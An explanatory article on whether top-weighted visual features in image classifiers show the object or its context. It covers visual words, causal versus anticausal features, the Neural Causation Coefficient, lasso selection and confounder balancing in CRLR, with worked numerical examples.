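# Do Top-Ranked Visual Features Show the Object or Only Its Context? Checking Feature-Selection Explanations in Image Classification

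## From an image to a ranked list of features

An image classifier is a program that assigns a label, such as "dog" or "train", to a picture. It learns from pictures that people have already labelled. Most classifiers first turn a picture into a list of numbers, called features, which each measure some aspect of its appearance, and then combine the features into a score for each label. When the combination is a weighted sum, the weights show which features count most towards "dog". Researchers often present the features with the highest weights as an explanation of the classifier, and some conclude from them that the classifier relies on the object rather than its usual surroundings.

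*Causally Regularized Learning with Agnostic Data Selection Bias* (Shen, Cui and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a dog classifier whose training images show most dogs on grass. Grass features have high weights because grass and the label "dog" went together in those images. The classifier therefore correctly labels a new picture of a dog on grass but mislabels a picture of a dog in snow, which contains no grass.

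Suppose a researcher publishes the five highest-weighted features of a dog classifier. If all five are patches of lawn, the classifier is clearly relying on the background. If they fall on noses and fur, a reader may conclude that the score depends on the dog and that the classifier will also work in snow. Whether that conclusion is justified depends on what the features are and what their weights measure.

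### Visual words

Shen and colleagues described their images with visual words, a technique older than today's deep networks. They chose it because its features are easy to display, since each one corresponds to patches that a person can look at. The idea comes from text search, where a program can represent a document by how often each word occurs in it. Sivic and Zisserman (2003), in *Video Google*, applied this idea to finding objects in feature films, and Csurka, Dance and colleagues, in *Visual Categorization with Bags of Keypoints*, applied it to image classification. The procedure has four steps.

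A detector searches the picture for small regions where the brightness changes in a distinctive way, such as corners and blobs. With the method in Lowe's *Distinctive Image Features from Scale-Invariant Keypoints* (2004), a typical photograph of 500 by 500 pixels yields about 2,000 of them. These detectors skip smooth areas. *Introduction to the Bag of Features Paradigm for Image Classification and Retrieval* (O'Hara and Draper, 2011) gives the example of a film still of a woman running along a city pavement, where the detector left about half of the image unsampled because the concrete had so little texture. Other systems avoid this by taking patches on a regular grid, which covers both the object and its surroundings.

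**Describing each patch.** The program converts each patch into a fixed number of measurements. Lowe's descriptor, SIFT (Scale-Invariant Feature Transform), divides the patch into a grid of four by four cells and records how strongly the brightness changes in eight directions in each cell, which gives 128 numbers. SURF, the descriptor that Shen and colleagues used, has only 64. It also uses four by four cells but stores four sums for each: the total change in brightness across the cell, the total change down it, and the same two totals with every change counted as positive (Bay, Ess and colleagues, 2007, *Speeded-Up Robust Features (SURF)*). In a cell full of fine stripes, the changes from light to dark cancel those from dark to light, so the signed total is small while the unsigned total is large. In a smooth cell, all four sums are low. SURF uses no colour, so a "grass" feature built on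 it can capture the texture of the blades but not their green.

The program builds a vocabulary by pooling the descriptions of patches from many training images and sorting them into clusters of similar patches. A common method, k-means, assigns each description to the nearest of *k* cluster centres, moves each centre to the mean of its members, and repeats. Each final cluster is a visual word. Csurka and colleagues had 1,776 images with about 640,000 interest points, and chose 1,000 words after finding that 2,500 reduced the errors only slightly.

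For a new picture, the program assigns each patch to the nearest visual word, counts how often each word occurs and usually divides each count by the total. A vocabulary of 1,000 words gives 1,000 numbers per picture. Researchers call the result a bag of visual words because it keeps the counts and discards the patches' positions.

The classifier's input doesn't include the location of each patch, so a patch of fur on the dog and a similar patch on a rug add to the same count. K-means groups patches by similarity alone, without any list of object parts. Csurka and colleagues warn that a visual word need not have a repeatable meaning such as "eyes" or "car wheels". A feature name such as "dog nose" is a person's interpretation of the patches in one cluster.

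### Features from a deep network

Most current image classifiers are deep networks, which learn their features instead of using a vocabulary of visual words. A deep network passes the image through many layers, each of which computes new numbers from those of the previous layer, and training adjusts all the layers together. The numbers in the last layer before the output are the features, and ResNet-50, a widely used network from 2015, has 2,048 of them. The final step is usually the same weighted sum that a visual-word classifier uses, so a researcher can also rank the learned features by weight.

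The learned features are harder to display. They don't correspond to clusters of patches, and in a network such as ResNet-50 each feature is an average over positions across the whole image, where the value at each position may depend on a large part of the image. Shen and colleagues left deep networks out of their image experiments for a different reason. They were testing how classifiers cope with unfamiliar surroundings, and their thousands of images were too few to train a network from scratch. A pretrained network would have undermined the test because it would have already learned from millions of images covering almost every context.

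### Weights, contributions and the ranking

A linear classifier computes its score for one label as

s = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

where x₁ to xₙ are the feature values of the picture, w₁ to wₙ are the weights, and b is a constant. The weights are the same for every picture. The product wⱼxⱼ is the contribution of feature *j* to the score of one particular picture, and it depends on how much of that feature the picture contains.

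Shen and colleagues use logistic regression as their linear classifier. It turns the score s into a probability, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), so a score of zero means even odds. Training picks the weights that minimize the total penalty over the training images. The penalty for an image of a dog is log(1 + e⁻ˢ), which shrinks as the score rises, and the penalty for an image without a dog is log(1 + eˢ), which shrinks as the score falls. Any word that is more common in the dog images than in the others can therefore get a positive weight, even if it lies on the lawn rather than the animal, because the penalty has no term for where the word lies.

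An invented example shows how weights and contributions can differ. In it, three visual words have non-zero weights for "dog", and b is −0.70. Two pictures show the same dog, one on grass and one in snow.

| Visual word | Weight | Share of patches, on grass | Contribution, on grass | Share of patches, in snow | Contribution, in snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nose | 5 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
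| Fur | 3 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Grass blades | 2 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| Score, including b | | | 0.30 | | −0.30 |

The classifier gives "dog" a probability of about 57 per cent on grass and about 43 per cent in snow, so it gets the snow picture wrong. Ranking the features by weight puts the nose first and the fur second, and a reader who saw only the top two would notice no problem. Ranking them by contribution puts grass first for the grass picture, because grass fills so much of the frame.

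The gap narrows when the features record only whether a word is present (1) or absent (0), which is the kind of feature Shen and colleagues use to set out their method. A word then contributes exactly its weight if it is present and nothing if it is absent. But a list of five words leaves out the rest of the vocabulary, whose many small contributions can add up to more than those of the top five.

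For the same reason, the location of patches alone shows little about which ones determined the label. Csurka and colleagues show pictures that their system labelled correctly although most of the interest points lay on the background. Those points may have had weights near zero and barely affected the score, or they may have supplied much of it. Telling these cases apart requires both the weights and the counts.

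### Object features and context features

An object feature is a visual feature that responds mostly to pixels of the object named by the label. A context feature responds mostly to what surrounds the object, such as grass, water or rails. Both definitions include "mostly" because few visual words occur only on the object or only on its surroundings. In *The Visual Extent of an Object*, Uijlings, Smeulders and Scha (2011) built a vocabulary of 4,096 visual words for Pascal VOC, a standard collection of photographs with twenty kinds of object. They estimated how likely each word was to lie on an object of any of these kinds. No word had a probability above 90 per cent, and fewer than 2 per cent of the words had one above 75 per cent. But about 1 per cent of the words, mostly those describing even textures such as sky, had a probability above 90 per cent of lying on background.

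These figures count any of the twenty objects, so a word specific to dogs must be rarer still. They come from patches of only 8 by 8 pixels, but the proportions stayed the same when the patches were twice as wide. They are a reason for caution when an author shows a few pictures in which a word falls on a dog, since the same word may fall on other things in pictures the author did not print.

Someone has to mark the object in an image before we can tell whether a patch lies on it. A bounding box is a rectangle drawn around the object, while a segmentation mask marks its individual pixels. Boxes take less work, and the Pascal VOC 2010 data that Uijlings and colleagues used had about 10,100 images with boxes and about 1,900 with masks. But a box around a standing dog also includes the grass between its legs, so that grass is counted as part of the dog.

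Marking objects with boxes or with masks can lead to different results. Uijlings and colleagues trained classifiers separately on the marked objects and on their surroundings. With boxes, the object was the better guide for all twenty classes, but with masks, boats and birds were as easy to recognise from their surroundings as from the object itself. The researchers suggest that the object seemed stronger in the box experiment partly because the boxes included some context. Masks are also imprecise at the edges, because the Pascal annotators left a zone of about 5 pixels around each object's outline. With either method, a patch on the outline includes both sides.

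### Selection bias and the uses of context

Standard training methods assume that the training and test images are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that they are drawn independently from a single distribution. For the dog classifier, this would mean that lawns, beaches and snowfields appear behind dogs in the same proportions in both sets. A classifier that depends on grass can then do well on the test, because the test images have as much grass as the training images. Good test accuracy therefore cannot show whether the score depends on the dog.

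The assumption fails under selection bias, which occurs when the way images are collected makes some contexts appear with some labels more often than they do elsewhere. This can happen unintentionally, for example because people photograph their dogs where they walk them. To imitate this bias, Shen and colleagues sorted photographs of each of ten categories into five contexts, which for dogs were grass, beach, car, sea and snow. They trained on three contexts, with about two-thirds of the training images from one of them, and tested on a context absent from the training images. They call the bias "agnostic" when the person training the classifier does not know how later images will differ.

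Relying on context is not always a mistake. A distant boat may cover so few pixels that the water around it is better evidence. In the highest-scoring boat pictures that Uijlings and colleagues examined, water and sky raised the score, while the boat region lowered it on balance. For more than half of the twenty classes, their classifier did better with the object and its surroundings than with the object alone. For dogs, the surroundings added almost nothing, so a dog classifier does not need to rely on grass. Whether it does depends on the training pictures.

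Researchers have disagreed about how large the effect of context is. In *Local features and kernels for classification of texture and object categories*, Zhang, Marszalek and colleagues (2007) tested the influence of background correlations on an earlier Pascal collection and, according to Uijlings and colleagues, found it marginal. That collection had only four classes, so the later result on twenty classes seems the better guide. Uijlings and colleagues also found that surroundings separated broad groups such as furniture, animals and land vehicles, but caused confusion within a group, since a cow and a sheep may stand in the same field. Once the object's location was known, the surroundings brought little improvement except for birds and tables.

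The value of context also depends on where people use the classifier. In one experiment, Shen and colleagues used features of WeChat users to predict whether each user liked an advertisement. They trained on users in their twenties. Their method, Causally Regularized Logistic Regression (CRLR), is designed to give weight only to features with a stable effect on the label. On other users in their twenties, it predicted about as well as ordinary methods, which exploit any correlation. On the three older groups, CRLR made the smallest errors.

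## What it means to call a visual feature causal

Shen and colleagues wrote that their method, CRLR, recognises a dog because "it detects the causal features like dog nose and fur". "Causal" here could mean that the feature brings about the label, that altering the feature changes the classifier's output, or that the feature predicts the label equally well in every setting, in snow as well as on lawns. These claims need different evidence, and a feature can satisfy one but not another.

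Replacing the grass with snow in the invented classifier's picture of a dog lowers the score from 0.30 to −0.30, and the classifier no longer answers "dog". The grass therefore affects the output, but it doesn't predict dogs equally well everywhere, because in a collection of farm photographs most of it would surround cows and sheep. A visual word for the dog's paws could show the reverse. It would indicate a dog about as reliably on a beach as on a lawn, but if training gave it a weight of zero, changing its value would leave the score unchanged.

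In a weighted sum, changing the value of any feature with a non-zero weight changes the score. Even the grass features of a badly biased classifier are causal in this sense, so an author who presents the causality of top-ranked features as a merit must be claiming something more.

An experiment with coloured digits in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky and colleagues, 2019) shows the difference in a trained network. The researchers took MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, labelled digits 0 to 4 one way and 5 to 9 another, and flipped a quarter of the labels at random. They coloured each digit red or green to match its final label, with exceptions in 20 per cent of the images in one training set and 10 per cent in the other. In the test set the exceptions rose to 90 per cent, which reversed the link between colour and label. After ordinary training, a network classified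 87.4 per cent of the training images correctly but only 17.1 per cent of the test images, where random guessing would give 50 per cent. Colour largely determined the network's output, although it did not cause the label and did not predict it equally well in every setting.

### Parents and children of the label

Shen and colleagues define causal variables as the "father nodes of outcome" in a causal graph. In such a graph, which follows the tradition of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, each variable is a point, and an arrow runs from each cause to its direct effects. The father nodes, or parents, of a variable are therefore its direct causes. Shen and colleagues treat the label as the outcome and each visual feature as a possible cause. They also assume that the probability of the outcome, given its causes, stays the same in every setting. When they call a feature causal, they therefore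 mean both that it brings about the label and that it predicts the label stably.

Arjovsky and colleagues state that a prediction rule stays valid in every setting if and only if it uses only the direct parents of the outcome. The settings can differ in many ways, as long as the average outcome for given values of its parents stays the same. Shen and colleagues computed the outcome in their simulated data from the causal variables, so those variables are its parents.

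In a photograph, by contrast, the object produces the feature. If the outcome is the presence of a dog, the nose is in the picture because the dog is there, so the arrow runs from the dog to the nose. This makes the nose a child of the outcome, or an anticausal feature. *Causality-aware counterfactual confounding adjustment for feature representations learned by deep models* (Chaibub Neto, 2020) uses this kind of graph for pictures of cows and camels, with one arrow from the animal to the pixels and another from the surroundings to the pixels. No arrow joins the animal to its surroundings. The two are associated in the data because of where the pictures come from, for example organic farms in France for the cows and Middle Eastern deserts for the camels. The association would be weaker in a collection from Africa, with cows on dry grassland. In this graph, the pixels that show the cow's hide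 and those that show the green pasture are both effects, and neither cause the cow to be there.

Anticausal features can still be useful in new settings, but they don't guarantee stable prediction. *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning* (2022) explains that these features may look the same for a given label in every setting, while the labels become more or less common. Suppose the nose word occurs in 80 per cent of pictures with a dog and 10 per cent of pictures without one, wherever the pictures come from. If half of a collection shows dogs, a picture containing the word shows a dog 89 per cent of the time. If only a tenth of the collection shows dogs, that figure drops to 47 per cent.

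### What the annotator sees

The causal direction changes if "label" means the word that a person attached to the picture. Arjovsky and colleagues set out this argument in an invented conversation between two students, Eric and Irma. Irma recalls a lecture in which Bernhard Schölkopf described digit recognition as anticausal, since the digit the writer had in mind produced the pixels. Eric replies that a classifier learns to predict human annotations, which people produce by looking at the pixels, so the pixels are the cause. Several people often annotate each image to make the answer nearly certain. If they follow the same process in every setting, the probability of a label given the image will also stay the same. *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) presents these as opposing opinions on whether digit recognition is causal.

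Irma points out that the argument doesn't cover some cases, such as an X-ray whose label comes from a biopsy on the same patient, because no one produced that label by looking at the X-ray. Tagged photographs may fall in between. Shen and colleagues took their pictures from YFCC100M, a collection of 100 million tagged images, and a photographer who tags a picture may rely on memory of the dog as well as on the picture.

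The argument does explain the definition in CRLR. The sight of a nose can lead an annotator to write "dog", so the nose can be a parent of the annotation. But an annotation may also have causes outside the object. When an animal is small and blurred, an annotator may write "dog" rather than "fox" because of a lawn and a lead.

The argument also does not show that any single feature predicts the label equally well across collections. Eric's claim is about the probability of a label given the whole image, but a ranked list includes only a few visual words. In the example with 89 and 47 per cent, the nose word would be a much better guide to the label in one collection than in the other even if the annotators labelled every picture correctly.

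Eric and Irma agree that even with perfect annotations, ordinary training can fail when the test images lie outside the range of the training images or when there are too few examples. Both conditions held in Shen and colleagues' image experiment. Under these conditions, a classifier can give grass a high weight even though no annotator paid attention to it. Chaibub Neto accepts that looking at a picture causes a person to label it, but he treats this as separate from the process in the world that generated the data, which is the one he models.

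### Causes defined by altering the picture

A researcher can find out which features an annotator responds to by altering the picture and asking again. Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2014), in *Visual Causal Feature Learning*, use this idea to define a visual cause. They consider a behaviour T, such as a person's answer to "Does this image contain the digit 7?", and compare two probabilities. P(T | I = i) is the probability of the behaviour when image i happens to occur. P(T | man(I = i)) is its probability when an experimenter changes the pixels, and nothing else, to make image i. Two images belong to the same causal class if the second probability is the same for both. The visual cause of the behaviour is the feature that distinguishes these classes.

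Chalupka and colleagues give an example with black bars, in which two hidden coin flips determine whether an image contains a vertical bar and whether it contains a horizontal one. The behaviour depends on the horizontal bar and, separately, on the coin flip behind the vertical bar. Both bars predict the behaviour equally well. However, drawing a vertical bar on an image doesn't change the coin flip, so it doesn't make the behaviour more likely. Only the horizontal bar is therefore a visual cause, and they call the vertical bar a spurious correlate.

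They trained a network to make the smallest change to an image that would alter the behaviour, and checked its attempts by experiment. The network failed almost 40 per cent of the time at first and about 6 per cent after twenty rounds of learning from the results. By then it had also learned not to change the vertical bars. In a second experiment, paid online workers judged altered handwritten digits in the same way.

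Chalupka and colleagues agree with Eric about annotations. They describe any standard vision data set as "already causal data", because people assign the labels in an experimental setting. Their definition of a visual cause also requires that the behaviour comes after the image and that the image does not depict it. An annotation meets both conditions but the presence of a dog meets neither, so on this definition a nose can be a visual cause of the word "dog" but not of the dog's presence. Similarly, in their barometer example, moving the needle doesn't improve the weather, but seeing the reading may well make a person pack an umbrella.

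The definition covers robots and other perceiving systems, so a classifier can take the place of the person. Grass is then a visual cause of a biased classifier's answers, even if it has no effect on the annotators. To show that the classifier and the annotators respond to the same features, a researcher has to alter the same pictures for both.

Chalupka and colleagues also warn that a cause and a spurious correlate may involve the same pixels. For example, the cause might be the average brightness of an image and the correlate a shape within it. An experimenter must change the brightness while keeping the shape, which may be impossible in some images. A rectangle drawn on the image marks the pixels of both the cause and the correlate.

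### Looking for causal direction in photographs

Whether object features tend to be causes or effects of the object is partly an empirical question. Lopez-Paz, Nishihara and colleagues (2016), in *Discovering Causal Signals in Images*, tried to answer it using a large collection of photographs. They define causation between objects by imagining that one of them is removed. Removing a bridge would displace the car on it, but removing the car would leave the bridge intact. One category of object causes the presence of another if the second depends on the first in this way often enough, and the first depends on the second less often.

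A causal feature, in their terms, brings about the object's presence, as asphalt does for a car. An anticausal feature, such as a wheel, results from the object's presence. They also use the object's bounding box to separate object features from context features. They expected object features to tend to be anticausal, since many effects of an object's presence are its own parts. They did not expect a clear pattern for context features, because both asphalt, a cause, and the car's shadow, an effect, lie outside the car.

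No image collection records which features are causal, so Lopez-Paz and colleagues had to infer the direction of causation from a scatterplot of two variables, which is impossible without assumptions. One common assumption is that the effect equals some function of the cause plus noise that is independent of the cause. If the function is a straight line and both the cause and the noise are spread evenly over a limited range, the points form a band of constant height around the line. If the axes are swapped, the band's height varies along the horizontal axis, which shows that the swapped direction is wrong.

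Their Neural Causation Coefficient (NCC) is a network that learns to recognise such patterns. For a scatterplot of m points it computes

NCC = ψ( (1/m) Σ φ(xⱼ, yⱼ) )

where φ turns each point into a list of numbers, the sum averages these lists over all the points, and ψ turns the average into a verdict on the direction. Lopez-Paz and colleagues trained it entirely on synthetic scatterplots. They drew the cause from a mixture of one to five bell curves, passed it through a random smooth curve and added noise whose spread could vary. Each scatterplot appeared twice in training, the second time with its axes exchanged and the answer reversed.

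They tested NCC on the Tübingen pairs, a hundred sets of real measurements whose causal direction should be clear from the meaning of the variables (Mooij, Peters and colleagues, 2014, *Distinguishing cause from effect using observational data*). NCC was right on 79 per cent, against 75 per cent for the previous best method, which they reran on the same version of the data. An unofficial reimplementation by the GitHub user euphoria0-0, *Neural Causation Coefficient*, reached 78.74 per cent.

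For the photographs, Lopez-Paz and colleagues used ResNet-18, a smaller version of ResNet-50 that computes 512 features for each image. A second network used these features to score each image for twenty kinds of object, such as cars and dogs. They ran both networks on 99,309 images from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with boxes around the objects. They then applied NCC to a scatterplot for each of the 10,240 pairs of feature and category, with one point per image. For each category, they kept the 1 per cent of features that looked most causal and the 1 per cent that looked most anticausal, about five of each.

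They measured separately how far each feature depended on the object. For every image they made one version with the object's box blacked out and another with everything outside the box blacked out. The object ratio of a feature is

Σ |value without the object − original value| / Σ |original value|

summed over all images. The context ratio uses the version without the context instead. A feature with a high object ratio reacts strongly when the object disappears from the image.

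In all 20 categories, the top anticausal features had a higher average object ratio than the top causal features. When the researchers widened the selection to the top 20 per cent, this held in 16 of the 20. They found no consistent link between causal features and context. The difference in object ratio disappeared when they ranked the features by correlation instead of by NCC, so strength of association alone does not explain it.

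### How far the result reaches

If the result is right, it conflicts with the wording in CRLR. Features on the object, such as noses and fur, tend to be effects of the object's presence, which makes them anticausal. But the experiment is weaker evidence about causes than its title suggests.

Blacking out pixels shows only which part of the image a feature depends on. As Lopez-Paz and colleagues note, it is not an intervention on the scene. An intervention would require removing the dog from the park and taking another photograph, and this might change the rest of the scene, since the person holding the lead might leave too. The causal direction is inferred by NCC alone, and the inference can't be checked on these photographs because the true direction is unknown.

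In preliminary trials between whole objects, NCC's strongest results included "dining table causes chair", which is plausible, but also "bus causes car" and "television causes chair". There is no obvious reason why removing a bus would make the cars around it disappear. The scatterplots could also contain patterns that come from the network rather than from the scenes, because the network that scores the categories takes the 512 features as its input, and each feature can therefore help produce the score.

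Lopez-Paz and colleagues put the probability of finding the effect in all twenty categories by chance at 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million, the same as twenty heads in twenty tosses of a fair coin. This figure is correct only if the categories are independent, which they are not, because all twenty share the same 512 features and the same NCC, and one photograph may contain a chair, a dining table and a bottle. A few features that happen to react strongly could decide the result in several categories at once. The true probability is probably larger, but it can't be calculated from the published averages. If the categories were independent, 16 or more of the 20 would show the effect by chance about 0.6 per cent of the time.

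NCC's record on the Tübingen pairs does not remove these doubts. The pairs come from fields such as biology, climate science and economics, and even there the direction can be hard to detect. *Nonlinear Causal Discovery through a Sequential Edge Orientation Approach* (2025) reports a statistical test that could not determine the direction for more than 60 of 98 pairs. Rankings of methods on this benchmark are also unreliable, according to *One Ruler* (2026), because researchers use different subsets and weights and often tune their methods after seeing the results. Always choosing the more common answer scores 72.2 per cent, according to *Causal Direction from Convergence Time* (2026), which claims a score of 96 per cent. NCC could not benefit from that imbalance, because its designers made its answer reverse when the two variables are swapped.

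Later work has mostly built on the finding. *A Review and Roadmap of Deep Learning Causal Discovery* (2022) describes the link as "proven to exist". In *Exploiting Causality Signals in Medical Images*, Carloni and Colantonio (2023) apply the idea to medical images but replace NCC with conditional probabilities, comparing how likely one feature is given another with the reverse. They call the asymmetries weak signals of causality. Even this description may be too strong, since the two probabilities differ whenever one feature is more common than the other. For example, dogs and noses would show such an asymmetry if some dogs faced away from the camera.

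### On the object and causal

The difference between a feature lying on an object and a feature causing the object's presence follows from the definitions and does not depend on the experiment with NCC. Examples involving a dog can illustrate every combination of the two properties.

| Relation to the dog's presence | Mostly inside the dog's box | Mostly outside the dog's box |
|---|---|---|
| Helps bring the dog there | A food bowl between its paws | A lawn where owners exercise their dogs |
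| Is there because of the dog | Nose and fur | Shadow, or paw prints in snow |

Drawing the top-ranked features on a photograph can show whether they belong to the object or its context, but not whether they are causes or effects of the object, which depends on how the scene came about. Knowing whether a feature is a cause or an effect would not settle how well it predicts in a new setting. A dog's nose and its paw prints are both effects of the dog, but the prints are of no use for recognizing a dog on a pavement.

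## How the features are ranked, and what a high weight shows

The training procedure determines which features rank highest, and therefore which ones are drawn on a photograph. Shen and colleagues compared CRLR with ordinary logistic regression and with logistic regression under an L1 penalty. All three compute a weighted sum of the same visual words, but they can rank the words differently because they divide the weight differently among words that tend to occur together.

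### Logistic regression and the L1 penalty

In ordinary logistic regression, a visual word's weight reflects what the word adds to the prediction given the other words, not how well it predicts the label by itself. Suppose three visual words all respond to dogs' noses and always occur together, and their weights must add up to 6. Weights of 6, 0 and 0 give the same predictions as weights of 2, 2 and 2. But a grass word with a weight of 3 would rank second if one nose word had all the weight, and first if the three shared it equally.

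Training usually includes a penalty on large weights to keep the classifier from fitting accidental patterns in the training images. An L2 penalty, the sum of the squared weights, is 36 for the first split and 12 for the second, so training spreads the weight evenly. An L1 penalty, the sum of the absolute values, is 6 for both. Slight differences in how well the three words fit the training images then determine how the weight is divided, and one word can receive nearly all of it. With a different sample of photographs, it could be another of the three.

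Researchers use the L1 penalty because it sets many weights to exactly zero, which gives a short list of features. The penalty grows by a fixed amount λ for every unit of weight, so a word stays at zero unless giving it a small weight reduces the loss by more than λ per unit. An L2 penalty adds almost nothing for a very small weight, so most words keep a nonzero weight.

Linear regression with an L1 penalty is known as the lasso. Zhao and Yu (2006), in *On Model Selection Consistency of Lasso*, studied when the lasso finds the variables that truly determine the outcome, given enough data. They derived a requirement they call the irrepresentable condition. It can be checked for an irrelevant variable by predicting that variable from the relevant ones with linear regression and adding up the coefficients, after reversing the sign of any coefficient whose variable has a negative true weight.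 The total must lie between −1 and 1. Otherwise, the lasso may fail to tell the irrelevant variable from the relevant ones, no matter how much data there is or how strong the penalty is.

Their smallest example has three variables and 1,000 observations. The outcome is 2x₁ + 3x₂ plus noise. The third variable has no effect of its own but overlaps with the other two:

x₃ = ⅔x₁ + ⅔x₂ + ⅓e

where e is independent noise. The coefficients add up to 4/3, so the condition fails. The lasso selected x₃ first and never removed it as the penalty weakened. The covariances explain why it came first, since x₃ has a covariance of about 3.3 with the outcome, against 2 for x₁ and 3 for x₂. When Zhao and Yu changed the weight of x₁ from 2 to −2, the total fell to zero and the lasso could exclude x₃.

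A lawn word that occurs with both noses and fur could behave like x₃. According to Zhao and Yu, the lasso shrinks the weights of the relevant variables too much, and a correlated irrelevant variable compensates for part of that shrinkage. They proved this for linear regression, so it suggests only that the same could happen in a logistic classifier.

They also used random correlation matrices to test how often the condition holds. It always held with 8 variables, one of them relevant. With 256 variables, it held in 19.5 per cent of cases when 32 were relevant and in none of 1,000 cases when 64 were. These percentages do not apply directly to words in photographs, whose correlations are not random. But a vocabulary of 1,000 words is larger than any set in the simulation, and many of its words may help identify a dog.

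### Confounder balancing in CRLR

The L1 penalty acts only on the feature weights. CRLR also gives each training image a weight, using an idea from studies that compare treated and untreated people without randomly assigning the treatment. If the treated people are older, age may explain a difference in health between the groups. Age is then a confounder, and a researcher can remove its influence by giving more weight to older people in the untreated group until the average ages match.

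Shen and colleagues take each visual word in turn as the treatment. Images that contain the word are the treated group, and the rest are the control group. All the other words are possible confounders. Once the groups are alike in those other words, the remaining difference in how often the label is "dog" counts as the word's causal contribution. CRLR fits a single set of weights, one per image, that balances the groups as well as possible for all the words together, because a separate set for each word would require p × n weights for p words and n images.

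It minimizes

Σᵢ Wᵢ log(1 + exp((1 − 2Yᵢ)xᵢβ)) + λ₁ Σⱼ ‖mⱼ − kⱼ‖² + λ₂‖W‖² + λ₃‖β‖² + λ₄‖β‖₁ + λ₅(Σᵢ Wᵢ − 1)²

over the image weights W, none of which may be negative, and the feature weights β. The label Yᵢ is 1 for a dog and 0 otherwise, so the first term is the penalty of ordinary logistic regression with each image multiplied by its weight.

The second term is the balancing term. For each word j, mⱼ lists the weighted averages of all the other words over the images that contain word j (the treated group), and kⱼ lists the same averages over the images that do not (the control group). The term sums the squared differences between mⱼ and kⱼ over every word j. It equals zero when each word has the same weighted average in the treated and control groups of every other word.

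The λ₂ term keeps the weight from concentrating on a few images. The λ₃ and λ₄ terms are the L2 and L1 penalties on the feature weights, and the λ₅ term stops all the image weights from falling to zero.

The algorithm alternates between improving the feature weights and improving the image weights, holding the other set fixed each time. The first step is a weighted logistic regression with penalties. The second uses gradient descent and writes each image weight as a square so that it can't become negative. The algorithm repeats both steps until the total stops falling or it reaches a set number of rounds. For each of the p words, it has to average the other words over all n images, so the time per round is proportional to np², and doubling the vocabulary makes a round about four times as long.

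Shen and colleagues present this joint training as an advantage over choosing the causal features first and then training a classifier on them, because the result of that two-step method depends on the threshold for choosing features. The two-step method also did worse in their tests. But the formula implies that joint training can lower the weight of images the classifier gets wrong, because the classifier's loss is part of the total that the algorithm reduces when it adjusts the image weights. If the classifier currently relies on grass to recognize dogs, it gets a dog in snow wrong, and joint training may lower that image's weight when balancing requires a higher one. The size of λ₁ determines whether the classifier's loss or the balancing has the stronger effect.

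Reading the feature weights as causal requires an assumption called unconfoundedness. The measured features must include every confounder, so that among images alike in those features, the presence of a word is unrelated to anything else that affects the label.

### Balancing noses against grass

The following made-up example of the balancing step is not from the CRLR paper. A set of 100 images has only two visual words, "nose" and "grass", and an image is labeled "dog" exactly when it contains a nose.

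| Words in the image | Images | Dogs | Weight per image | Weighted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nose and grass | 40 | 40 | 0.625 | 25 |
| Nose only | 10 | 10 | 2.5 | 25 |
| Grass only | 10 | 0 | 2.5 | 25 |
| Neither | 40 | 0 | 0.625 | 25 |

Without weights, 40 of the 50 images with grass show dogs, compared with 10 of the 50 without grass. The label rates are 0.8 and 0.2, a difference of 0.6, although grass has no influence on the label. The nose word also appears in 80 per cent of the images with grass and 20 per cent of the others. With grass as the treatment, the balancing term is therefore 0.6², or 0.36. The term is also 0.36 with the nose as the treatment, so the total is 0.72.

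The weights in the table give each row the same total. After weighting, dogs appear in half of the images with grass and half of those without, so the difference for grass is zero. The difference for the nose is still 1, and the balancing term is zero.

Weighting makes the result less precise, because it now depends heavily on the 20 images in the two middle rows. The effective sample size, a common measure of this loss, is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. Here it is 100²/156.25, or 64, so averages over the weighted images are about as reliable as averages over 64 equally weighted images.

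The difference of 0.6 comes from looking at grass alone. A regression with both words and no penalty would not need grass, since the nose predicts the label perfectly. Balancing matters when a penalty shrinks the nose's weight. Suppose training minimizes the average squared error plus 0.25 times the sum of the squared weights, which is easier to solve by hand than logistic regression. The unweighted images then give the nose a weight of 0.45 and grass a weight of 0.16, because the weight on grass compensates for part of the reduction in the nose's weight. After balancing, the nose has a weight of 0.50 and grass has a weight of 0. An L1 penalty would exclude grass even without balancing, since the correlation between the two words is only 0.6 and the irrepresentable condition holds.

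### Where balancing fails

In that example, the nose fully determines the label. Real visual words are less reliable, because a dog may face away from the camera and a nose-like patch may appear on a toy. Suppose instead that the label matches the nose only 90 per cent of the time, and that we start with 800 images, 200 for each combination of nose and grass being present or absent. Grass is then unrelated to the label. Suppose also that an image enters the training set with probability 0.8 if grass matches the label (a dog on grass, or no dog and no grass) and with probability 0.2 otherwise. On average, 400 images remain.

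| Words in the image | Images kept | Dogs among them | Share of dogs before selection | Share of dogs after selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nose and grass | 148 | 144 | 90% | 97% |
| Nose only | 52 | 36 | 90% | 69% |
| Grass only | 52 | 16 | 10% | 31% |
| Neither | 148 | 4 | 10% | 3% |

The label rates with and without grass are again 0.8 and 0.2. Balancing gives the four rows equal totals, and the rates become 0.64 and 0.36. This reduces the difference from 0.6 to about 0.28 but doesn't remove it.

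It remains because the selection depended on the label. Balancing weights depend only on the features, so they can change how much each row counts but not the share of dogs within a row, which selection has already distorted. Among images with a nose and no grass, selection removed most of those with a dog and kept most of those without one. In the first example, each row had only one label, so selection could not distort the share of dogs within it.

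The problem is even clearer in logistic regression without penalties, which would give the nose a weight of 4.39 and grass a weight of 0 before selection. After selection, the nose's weight is the same, but grass has a weight of 2.77. Reweighting the rows doesn't change these weights, because the weighted sum already fits the share of dogs in every row exactly.

Shen and colleagues selected their simulated data in a similar way. They computed the outcome from the causal variables plus random noise, then kept each sample with a probability that depended on whether the irrelevant variables matched the outcome. CRLR's predictions still varied less than logistic regression's when this probability changed in the test data, which is consistent with a partial correction. Their photographs raise the same difficulty, because they fixed the proportions of the contexts separately within each category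 and so selected on the label and the context together.

Balancing also fails if some combinations never occur. Removing the 10 nose-only images from the first example leaves no dogs off grass, and so no information about what a dog looks like without grass. Noses then appear in 80 per cent of the images with grass and in none of the others. Positive weights cannot add noses to the second group, so the only way to make the groups equal is to give every dog image a weight of zero.

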